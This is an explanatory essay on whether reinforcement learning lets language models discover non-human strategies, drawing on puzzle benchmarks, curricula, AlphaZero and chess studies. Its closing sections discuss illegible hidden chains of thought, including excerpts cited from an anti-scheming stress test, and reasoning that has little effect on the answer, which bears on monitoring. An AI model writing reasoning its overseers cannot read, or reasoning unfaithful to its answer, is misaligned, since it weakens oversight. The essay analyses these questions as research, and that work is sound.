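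Many problems that look unsolvable for a model are only hard. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) let gpt-oss-120b write up to 64,000 tokens per response instead of 16,000, the share of problems it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* points out that a model can fail a problem eight times in a row and still be almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. A convincing test therefore needs a task that the model has failed a great many times before training, preferably one that can't have been in the pretraining data.

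### An invented programming language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. A part called a puller removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot in a direction that depends on that colour. A part called a painter adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language to describe the factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen either during pretraining.

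Their main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and never wrote a fully correct program. Those 12,800 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about one in 4,300. Training used 768 rollouts per step, so at that rate a correct program would have appeared every five or six steps. Ordinary training with a pass/fail reward made no progress, which is better evidence that the model was stuck.

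Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit by rewarding each program for the share of test tapes it handled correctly. This share rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct. This is probably partly because a program can easily earn partial credit without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

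Next, they switched this model back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the test puzzles almost every time. Training with partial credit had apparently made correct programs common enough for some to earn the pass/fail reward, even though it hadn't taught the model to solve the puzzles. Even if only one program in 10,000 were correct, the rollouts from 450 steps would include about 35 correct programs.

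Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", the term for when a network memorises its training examples and much later abruptly starts to generalise. The resemblance is loose, because here the score on the training puzzles was itself flat before it jumped. If each success makes the next one more likely, the waits between successes shrink, so the score can jump without the model having a sudden insight. The same model produced similar curves on two other kinds of task, as did a 14B model from another family on HAS.

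Putting earlier correct programs back among the rollouts shortened the plateau, although the climb that followed was slower. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue its response also helped, but made training less stable.

### Was the strategy a discovery?

Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover strategies that the base model couldn't execute. But the partial credit may have already pointed the model towards the answer. The same algorithm found nothing on the same puzzles without partial credit.

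Partial credit gives the model one number, the share of tapes its factory sorted correctly, and no instructions for building a better factory. To write the tests, the designer has to know what a correct program does, but not how it does it. The theorems on process rewards require far more of a checker. So in principle, this kind of partial credit could lead a model to a method that no person knows.

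The reply is right about the reward, but there is another reason to doubt that the strategy was a discovery. Sun and colleagues print one response from before training and one from after, both to the puzzle about blue, red, red, red. In the earlier response, the model already proposed a finite-state machine, which reads the tape one colour at a time and keeps track of how much of the pattern it has matched. The plan was sound, but the program rejected any tape that began with red, when it should have kept looking, and left out the keywords that mark each part as a puller.

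The trained model proposed the same plan and carried it out correctly. When a colour didn't fit, its program went back to the right earlier stage. The program also sent robots with empty tapes into an endless loop, which works because the rules count a trapped robot as rejected.

Two responses to one puzzle are limited evidence, but they suggest that training added the ability to carry out a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. The method, a finite-state machine, is taught in introductory computer science and is the natural way to search for a sequence. DELTA is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from almost no success to near-perfect success, but weak evidence that the model developed a new way of reasoning.

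To help, partial credit also has to increase as programs get closer to a full solution, and sometimes it doesn't. In a harder family, PREPEND, the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. Painters only add to the end, so the program has to put a marker and the new colours at the end, then move every original colour from the front to the back. With partial credit, the partial score rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a correct program. This may be because a program that does only half of the procedure usually produces a wrong tape.

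Programming is a favourable case because tests are easy to write. Mathematics has no equivalent, but a second language model can act as a judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model attempted 5,584 training problems from the MATH benchmark eight times each and failed every time on 823 of them. A 27-billion-parameter judge then looked for the step where a failed solution went wrong, so that training could distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. The judge's assessment of a step depends largely on its own pretraining, so it may well mark down a good step of an unfamiliar kind.

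### How far the skill carried over

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different part of DELTA, so their results don't show how far the Manufactoria skill extends. The model had to write programs that predict where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. It trained on six kinds of scene, including scenes with rotating containers, moving containers or gravity. The model already solved a few of the basic problems, so the researchers used a pass/fail reward from the start. The success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200.

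| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder than training) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Two trained features in one scene | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions with perfectly repeating paths | near 0% |

The success on combined scenes contrasts with *OMEGA*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which models failed to combine mathematical skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge the code for gravity with the code for a moving container without inventing a new line of reasoning.

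The repeating paths were meant to require an unconventional solution, in which the model notices the repetition and exploits it. The failures are a little ambiguous, because an accurate general simulator should also get these cases right, and the model may have written inaccurate ones. Still, nothing in the results suggests that practice on ordinary scenes led the model to unconventional ideas.

### Easier problems first

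A curriculum, which trains the model on easier problems before harder ones, can replace partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the Qwen model on three basic kinds of Manufactoria puzzle, then on an intermediate kind, and finally on HAS. When the intermediate puzzles required matching tapes to a repeating pattern, the model then mastered HAS almost completely. When they required reading the colours as binary digits and checking whether the number was large enough, its success rate on HAS stayed low. The two intermediate kinds were about equally difficult, so their resemblance to the final task made the difference.

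Choosing the right easier problems to train on first requires some idea of what the solution to the hard problem will involve, so a designer who does this contributes more than one who only writes tests. (In games, self-play removes the need to choose by providing an opponent that improves along with the learner.) If no person knows how to approach a problem, nobody can be sure which easier problems lead towards it.

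The curriculum in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a teacher. At the start of each of its three rounds, the current model attempts every training problem up to 256 times to show how hard each one is for it. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the current model can solve. The current model solved half of these only after many attempts and never solved the other half. It imitates the stronger model's solutions, then trains with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

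Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models had failed to solve 538 problems between them in 256 attempts. Afterwards they could solve 226 of these but must have lost the ability to solve 38 others, because the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

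However, the starting scores are suspiciously low. Two of the models solved only 10% and 12% of the 2025 AIME problems with 256 attempts at each, while random guessing would solve about 23%. Many of their responses probably contained no answer that the checker could read, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish in the right format. The gains also reflect both the ordering and the teacher's solutions, so the HAS experiment is cleaner evidence for curricula.

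### Hints and worked examples

A teacher can also give the model part of a solution and let it find the rest. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) started with 2,000 competition problems. The small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of them. During 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems, more than three quarters of those 147 stayed unsolved in eight attempts at each.

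DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, then wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers put the first part of each into the prompt as a hint. The table shows the untrained model's success on the 147 problems with eight attempts.

| Share of the teacher's solution in the prompt | None | A quarter | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

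The 2.2% without a hint corresponds to roughly one success in 360 attempts, so these problems weren't strictly impossible. But giving the model the first quarter of a solution had a very large effect, which suggests that it often lacked only a way to begin.

For training, Zhu and Han used 128 of the unsolved problems and gradually withdrew the hints. Each time a problem came up, the program chose a random hint length up to a limit. If at least half of the rollouts succeeded with a shorter hint, that length became the new limit, and the limit never rose. By the end, about 60% of the training prompts had no hint.

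Training raised the model's average on nine benchmarks from 36.8% to 47.3%, while the run on all 2,000 problems without hints reached 44.3%. On 90 AIME problems, its pass@256 rose from 57.8% to 70.0%, a gain of 11 problems, while the run without hints reached 60.0%. Imitating the same 128 teacher solutions raised the nine-benchmark average by only 3.0 points, so most of the improvement came from the model's own practice at finishing solutions.

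Practice on ordinary problems also helped considerably. Zhu and Han set aside 22 unsolved problems for testing, and the model's success rate on them rose from 0.6% to 23.9% after ordinary GRPO and to 31.8% after training with hints. Their label "unsolvable" therefore exaggerates how far out of reach such problems are, although 22 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

Worked examples of other problems give away less than hints do. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put two solved examples in half of the prompts at the start of training and steadily reduced that share to zero. Their most striking result was for Q, a terse language for financial databases that evaluates expressions from right to left. A 7B model with extra pretraining on Q solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO raised its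 score to 5.0%, and GRPO with examples raised it to 26.3%.

Both runs gave partial credit for each test passed, so this experiment also shows how partial credit can fall short. After ordinary GRPO, 89% of the model's programs were valid Q, but very few solved the problem. The run with examples in the prompt produced slightly fewer valid programs but five times as many correct ones. The examples did little without training, raising the untrained model's success rate only to 0.4%.

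On five kinds of puzzle, adding examples to GRPO training raised the scores of both small models tested by 1.3 to 22.3 points. With a different training algorithm, adding examples made the results worse on two of the five. The examples came from the task's designers and from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which wrote the reasoning for the puzzles, and the trained model learned to reason in the same way. In a word-sorting puzzle from Agashe and colleagues, it looked up the numerical code of each word's first letter, much as the examples did, while the model trained without examples gave a vague explanation and a wrong answer. The model kept reasoning this way after the examples were removed. Help meant only to get training started can thus determine the style of reasoning that reward then strengthens.

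### Supervised solutions for the hardest questions

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReLIFT, a method that gives the model complete solutions only for questions where reinforcement learning has failed. If all eight rollouts for a question are wrong during GRPO training, the program saves the question with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. When enough of these have accumulated, the model trains on them for one supervised step and then returns to reinforcement learning.

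Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReLIFT averaged 52.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 49.0% for imitation alone. But on the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the benchmarks, imitation alone did best, with 25.5% against 22.9% for ReLIFT and 17.5% for reinforcement learning. ReLIFT used about 8,600 of R1's solutions, while the model trained by imitation alone used 46,000. Accuracy was lower when the researchers filled ReLIFT's supervised steps with questions that the model could sometimes solve.

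Ma and colleagues describe questions the model fails eight times as beyond its current capabilities, which is too strong, for the reason given earlier. They concede that the method, as tested, amounts to distillation, though human experts could write the solutions instead. Either way, the new knowledge comes from outside the model. The trained model's responses also became closer to the teacher's in length, averaging about 3,500 tokens, compared with 2,200 after reinforcement learning alone and 5,500 after imitation alone. A model given a hint still has to finish the solution in its own words, whereas the supervised steps here train it to reproduce R1's reasoning from beginning to end.

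### Rewards for novelty

The remaining approach is to improve the model's own search. One way is to use its failures. *LatentRevise* (2026) revises a model's failed attempts at problems it never solved and trains on the results, which improved its mathematics scores, especially at larger $k$. Another way is to reward the model for trying something different.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure difference using the network's internal activity. As the model writes, each token produces a long list of numbers in the network's last layer. Averaging these lists over a response and compressing the result gives a vector $h_i$ of 512 numbers. For a group of $k$ responses to the same prompt, the reward for response $y_i$ is

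$$r(x,y_i)+\beta\,h_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_jh_j^\top$$

where $r$ is the usual outcome reward, $\beta$ now sets the size of the bonus, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the group's vectors already cover. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same vector, of length one, and the eighth points in a direction at right angles to it. With a very small $\lambda$, the eighth gets a bonus of about $\beta$ and each of the others about $\beta/7$. The rewards therefore differ even when all eight answers are wrong, so the update is no longer zero and pushes the model towards the unusual response.

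With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO showed the usual loss at large $k$, falling below the starting model, while the model trained with the bonus matched or beat it. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256. It found the solutions through its own search, without being given any. However, much of this benefit comes from keeping abilities that ordinary training would have made rare, rather than from solving problems the model could never solve.

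Tuyls and colleagues also checked whether the responses were new by measuring how likely each response to a MATH problem was under the starting model. Ordinary GRPO produced more likely responses than the starting model did, as sharpening would, while training with the bonus produced less likely ones. The bonus therefore moved the model away from its usual text. But it rewards unusual responses whether they are right or wrong, and an unlikely response may only be an odd way of writing a routine solution.

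The search also depends on pretraining. In a related test without any training, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to pick varied responses from a large pool, then counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. The strongest models almost always benefited, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their internal activity didn't reliably reflect which differences mattered. Very random sampling caused a similar problem because it produced incoherent responses that probably scored as novel but were no more likely to be right. If two lines of reasoning differ in a way the network has never learned to represent, their vectors will be nearly the same, and the stranger one will get no extra bonus.

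## How does reinforcement learning succeed in games without human examples?

Every method described so far, including the bonus for novelty, starts from a network pretrained on human text. In board games, reinforcement learning has succeeded without pretraining. In 2017, DeepMind took a network with random parameters, gave it the rules of Go, and had it play against itself. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier program, including one that had beaten the best human professionals 60–0. This is the standard example of reinforcement learning finding strategies that people had not found.

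### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, learned in the same order as a language model. According to Google DeepMind, it first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one.

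AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo began by imitating human players, so move 37 is not a product of learning without humans, though people often cite it as one. Humans can also play moves rated that unlikely, since Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win, had the same estimated chance.

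A whole solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be at the edge of a language model's effective support, but a single Go move with the same probability is easier to reach. With 36 stones on the board, at most 325 points were empty, so a long enough search could try the move and see what followed.

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with earlier versions of AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

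| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training, and a larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after 40 days. The match against Master better shows the effect of starting from human games, because Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as Zero. Master, which started from human games, was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. Master's handcrafted features may explain some of that gap. Starting from human games therefore made Master somewhat weaker at most, and didn't keep it near human level.

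AlphaGo Zero also often chose the same moves as human professionals. On positions from professional games, its network's first choice matched the professional's move 49.0% of the time after the three-day training run and 51.3% after the 40-day run, compared with 54.3% for a network trained to imitate human players. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favour variations that nobody had known. It learned surprisingly late to play ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once.

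*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, though 5,000 specialised chips were generating its practice games. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. During training, it found and often played each of the 12 most common human openings.

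The overlap with human chess extends to the network's internal activity. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted simple formulas to predict human concepts from that activity, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The formulas could predict many concepts at least in part, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. However, its openings didn't retrace the history of human play. Its activity also came to match Stockfish's measure of threats early on, but matched it less well as AlphaZero got stronger.

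Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar drift within another strong chess network. Human concepts could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They call what the deeper layers encode "alien representations", but those layers may simply be selecting a move, and failing to find a known concept in them doesn't establish that they contain an unknown one.

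Learning without human examples thus produced both familiar and new ideas. The rules of a game favour some ideas no matter who is learning the game, and the same may be true of mathematics.

### What made blind search workable

The first advantage of Go is that every game has a winner, even when both players move at random, so an untrained network gets an informative reward from its first game. A language model with random parameters would practically never solve a mathematics problem, so its reward would stay at zero.

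Self-play, in which the program is its own opponent, keeps the reward informative. Each side wins about half the time however strong the program becomes, so it never gets only losses, the equivalent of a group of rollouts that all fail. To keep the opponent strong, AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far and replaced that network only when a newer one beat it in more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero used the latest network instead.

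Still, the result of a game provides at most one bit of information. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, so their results could supply at most 4.9 million bits, slightly less than the maximum from the rewards used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a language model. But AlphaGo Zero could also use the rules of the game to produce a training signal for every move.

That lesson came from Monte Carlo tree search. From a position $s$, the network gives each legal move $a$ a prior probability $P(s,a)$ and estimates who will win. The search then plays out possible continuations, choosing at each point the move with the highest sum of its average estimated result so far and a bonus:

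$$U(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$N$ counts how often the search has tried a move, and $c$ is a constant. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and for moves that the search has rarely tried. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program picked its move according to how often the search had tried each one.

Training then adjusted the network to agree with the search. With $\boldsymbol\pi$ for the search's move probabilities, $\mathbf p$ for the network's, $z$ for the actual result and $v$ for the predicted one, the loss was

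$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^\top\log\mathbf p$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to imitate. The table of ratings indicates how good a teacher the search was: adding it to the finished network raised its rating by 2,130 points. This works much like a process reward. The theorems on process rewards left open where a checker for an unsolved problem would come from, and in Go the search constructs a fallible one from the rules and the network's own estimates.

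The prior can still keep the search from trying a move. Suppose that after 1,600 simulations one move has a prior of 50% and 1,000 visits, while a second has a prior of 0.01% and no visits. Their bonuses are $0.02c$ and $0.004c$, so if the moves look equally good otherwise, the search continues to pick the first. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. On average, this raises the second move's prior to nearly 0.08% and its bonus to about $0.03c$, while the first move's bonus falls to $0.015c$, so the search tries the second move.

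Learning can tolerate such noise because Go offers at most 362 choices per turn, including a pass. The number of possible games is still comparable to the number of possible texts. Without captures, 200 moves can be played in about $10^{480}$ ways, and there are about $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. More importantly, any sequence of legal moves is a real game with a result, while nearly every sequence of random tokens is gibberish.

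Finally, the program had the exact rules and could simulate their consequences with almost no computation. If its games averaged 200 moves, the three-day run included about 1.6 trillion simulations.

The resulting skill is narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

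Humans may be able to learn strategies that no human has found. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* by extracting concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and a worse line that it had rejected, and looked for the simplest direction that was more active in the chosen line:

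$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ge v^\top z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen and rejected lines. Nobody had to name the concept in advance, so this method can find concepts that a search for known ones would miss.

The researchers then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another network without it improved after training on examples, and novel if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. The researchers turned each remaining concept into chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would attack the exposed black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

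Each grandmaster first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave these scores in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the samples are small. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases, so each score is probably based on 12 to 16 puzzles, and the fourth player's gain would be a single puzzle. Some of the improvement may come from practice, or from learning that the solutions tend to be quiet, unnatural moves. The players also failed to learn at least one concept.

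These ideas meet only the first half of the definition of alien cognition, because the world's best players often didn't see them but could follow them after a few examples. However, the study had already filtered out concepts that another network couldn't learn, and any concepts beyond human understanding would most likely have been among those. The study is good evidence that people can understand ideas that didn't come from humans, but it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

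### Games that needed human examples

Reinforcement learning needed more than self-play and a clear winner in StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. A player has up to $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and hidden information makes tree search much harder. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in 2019, to imitate human players in 971,000 replays. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind also penalised AlphaStar for diverging from the network trained on those replays and rewarded it for following human opening strategies.

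The contrast was even sharper in Minecraft, an open-ended building game. In 2022 OpenAI pretrained an agent called VPT on about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. Reinforcement learning then taught it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled humans over 20 minutes. An agent given the same training from random parameters earned almost no reward, even though it could also earn reward for the intermediate tools and materials. An agent pressing random keys rarely even chops down a tree, which is the first step.

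In 2023 the Dreamer agent, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, overcame that limit by learning to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It learned a predictive model of the game and practised inside it, in effect using the model as a simulator that took little compute to run. Dreamer's task was somewhat easier than VPT's, but the need for human data evidently depends on the method as well as on the game.

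### Reward in place of pretraining

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose extending AlphaZero's approach from games to language. They argue that training a model to predict human text leaves it in a "local minimum", a way of reasoning that later reinforcement learning can't easily escape. Text mostly records conclusions without the thinking behind them, so a model can predict it well from surface patterns.

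Han and colleagues tested the idea on a 9×9 Go board. A network trained from scratch by reward won all its games against one that only imitated the top 100 players. It won 92% of its games against a network that first imitated those players and then trained by reward with a strong KL penalty for drifting from what it had learned, and 66% when the penalty was weaker. Because the gap shrank with the penalty, the experiment shows mainly that the penalty held the network back. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same strategy. They add that language models degenerate into gibberish without such a penalty, but Yue and colleagues trained their language models without one.

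The second experiment used a 1.5B Qwen model and multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's test score from 89% to 93%. When supervised training on questions and answers without reasoning came first, the final score was 80%, because the model had learned to answer without reasoning. Both versions had been through ordinary pretraining, so the result is evidence about a bad cold start, as are the Countdown experiments with empty chains of thought.

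Han and colleagues also gave models simple tasks in two deliberately obscure programming languages. Average accuracy was about 12% in one and 29% in the other, which they interpreted as a failure to transfer reasoning. But in the harder language, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model with extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, printed two-letter words correctly 71% of the time after one example, while no other model exceeded 3%. If anything, this result favours adding reinforcement learning to pretraining over replacing pretraining.

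Han and colleagues suggest first training a network by reward on artificial tasks with few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules, and gradually enlarging the vocabulary. They consider it infeasible to start from random tokens with a vocabulary of about 40,000. To move to language, developers would keep the middle layers and retrain the input and output layers. In support, they point out that pretraining on code seems to help with language, and that even a network with random middle layers can learn modular arithmetic if its input and output layers are trained. They concede that the approach may cost too much and that badly chosen tasks could confine a model just as human text does.

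If it worked, the model's first habits of reasoning would come from artificial tasks instead of human writing. That would remove much of the bias towards human styles of reasoning that pretraining creates, although people would still have designed the tasks, and the model would learn human language afterwards. None of the three experiments trains a language model this way.

### How far mathematics, code and other work resemble games

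| Condition | Go and chess | Formal proofs and code | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a beginner gets informative results | Yes | No, every attempt can fail | Rarely |
| An opponent or task of matching difficulty | Yes, through self-play | Partly, if the model sets its own problems | Hard to arrange |
| Search can judge single steps | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Few possible moves, all meaningful | Yes | No | No |
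| Exact, cheap checking | Yes | Yes, given a precise statement or good tests | No |

Mathematics and code, like games, allow results to be checked quickly and automatically. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal proof, and a computer can run a program in a fraction of a second. Unlike games, however, neither guarantees a first success, so language models rely on pretraining for it.

A model can imitate self-play by setting itself problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both write and solve programming puzzles, and a program checked the answers. The model received no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solved, which kept the difficulty near its own level. It needed no human-written puzzles, but pretraining had already taught it to write working code.

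Tree search has been harder to carry over to language models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an unsuccessful attempt inspired by AlphaZero. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished solutions. Tree search suits formal proofs better because a proof checker rejects invalid steps, though a valid step may not help complete the proof.

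Most other work has none of these advantages. No rules determine whether a business plan is good, its results may take years, and nobody can replay the market 1,600 times before each decision. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to find non-human methods in proofs and programs than in work judged by people or by models trained on human writing.

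## How unlike human reasoning is the reasoning of today's models?

Evidence about how language models trained with reinforcement learning reason comes from their chains of thought and from their results, such as proofs, which experts can study even when the chain of thought is secret. Both contain things that look strange to human readers, often for more ordinary reasons than a new style of cognition.

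### Mixed languages and odd words

DeepSeek traced R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) forced a bilingual reasoning model to stay in one language, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points. Perhaps switching helps, or perhaps the ban pushes the model into text it rarely wrote during training. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular switch would help or hurt, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by almost three points. This result is more informative because it shows that some switches help and others hurt. Whether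 or not a switch helps, a reader who knows both languages can follow the text.

The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is harder to follow. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes excerpts from its hidden chains of thought. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" appear where their dictionary meanings don't fit, and sometimes several come in a row with no clear meaning. o3 learned these English words in pretraining, but how often it uses them and what it uses them for have changed.

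Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) looked for such text more widely, in 14 reasoning models, and used another language model to grade readability. Many of the models, with the exception of Anthropic's Claude models, wrote some illegible reasoning and then gave their final answers in clear prose. Legibility got worse on harder questions.

### Code, noise or shorthand?

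Jose found mixed evidence that the strange text is a private code that helps the model think. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts are useful. But if they were, illegible responses to a question should also be right more often than legible ones, and Jose found no such correlation when sampling the same questions repeatedly.

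The removal test is also less decisive than it looks. Removing illegible passages leaves a chain of thought unlike anything the model was trained on, and may delete a number required for the next step. A fair test would compare the effect with that of removing the same amount of readable text.

Noise left over from training is a simpler explanation, and outcome rewards make it likely, because GRPO credits useless tokens along with useful ones. Suppose "illusions" is equally common in right and wrong responses. On average the updates don't change its probability, but in any one group of rollouts it will by chance be more common in the right or the wrong ones, so its frequency drifts. A weak KL penalty does little to correct this. Among thousands of words, a few will become much more frequent, and people notice those. Hard questions tend to need longer chains of thought, which leave more room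 for useless words.

The strange text could also be shorthand. If so, it should be shorter than ordinary text that does the same reasoning, and its terms should keep their meaning from one problem to the next, like the macros in Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter grammar. A model gains little by abbreviating unless it faces a tight length limit, like the one in that experiment, or a penalty for length. A string of repeated filler words is also hardly an abbreviation. Language mixing might be a mild case of shorthand if some ideas take fewer tokens in Chinese.

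Noise seems to be the best explanation for most of this, although the removal test is the main evidence against it. The three explanations can also coexist. A word that began as noise could become useful, since later training rewards whatever the model manages to do with it.

### Do the written steps matter?

A chain of thought can also be readable but have almost nothing to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RLVR prevents this.

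Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts a finished chain of $T$ tokens after the first $k$ and makes the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model now gives to the answer it originally chose, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole chain. The score is the average difference between the two over all the places to cut:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

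JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 10% during the first half of the chain and 90% from then on. With natural logarithms, each cut in the first half contributes 0.37 and each cut in the second half contributes zero, so the score is about 0.18. If the probability is 90% from the first token, the score is zero, because the model's answer was already settled before it wrote any reasoning.

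The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. A program deletes the answer from the text. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then attempts the problem twice, once with the question and the chain and once with the chain alone. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a puzzle collection also used in the ProRL experiments. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model would have given nearly the same answer on them with most of its reasoning missing.

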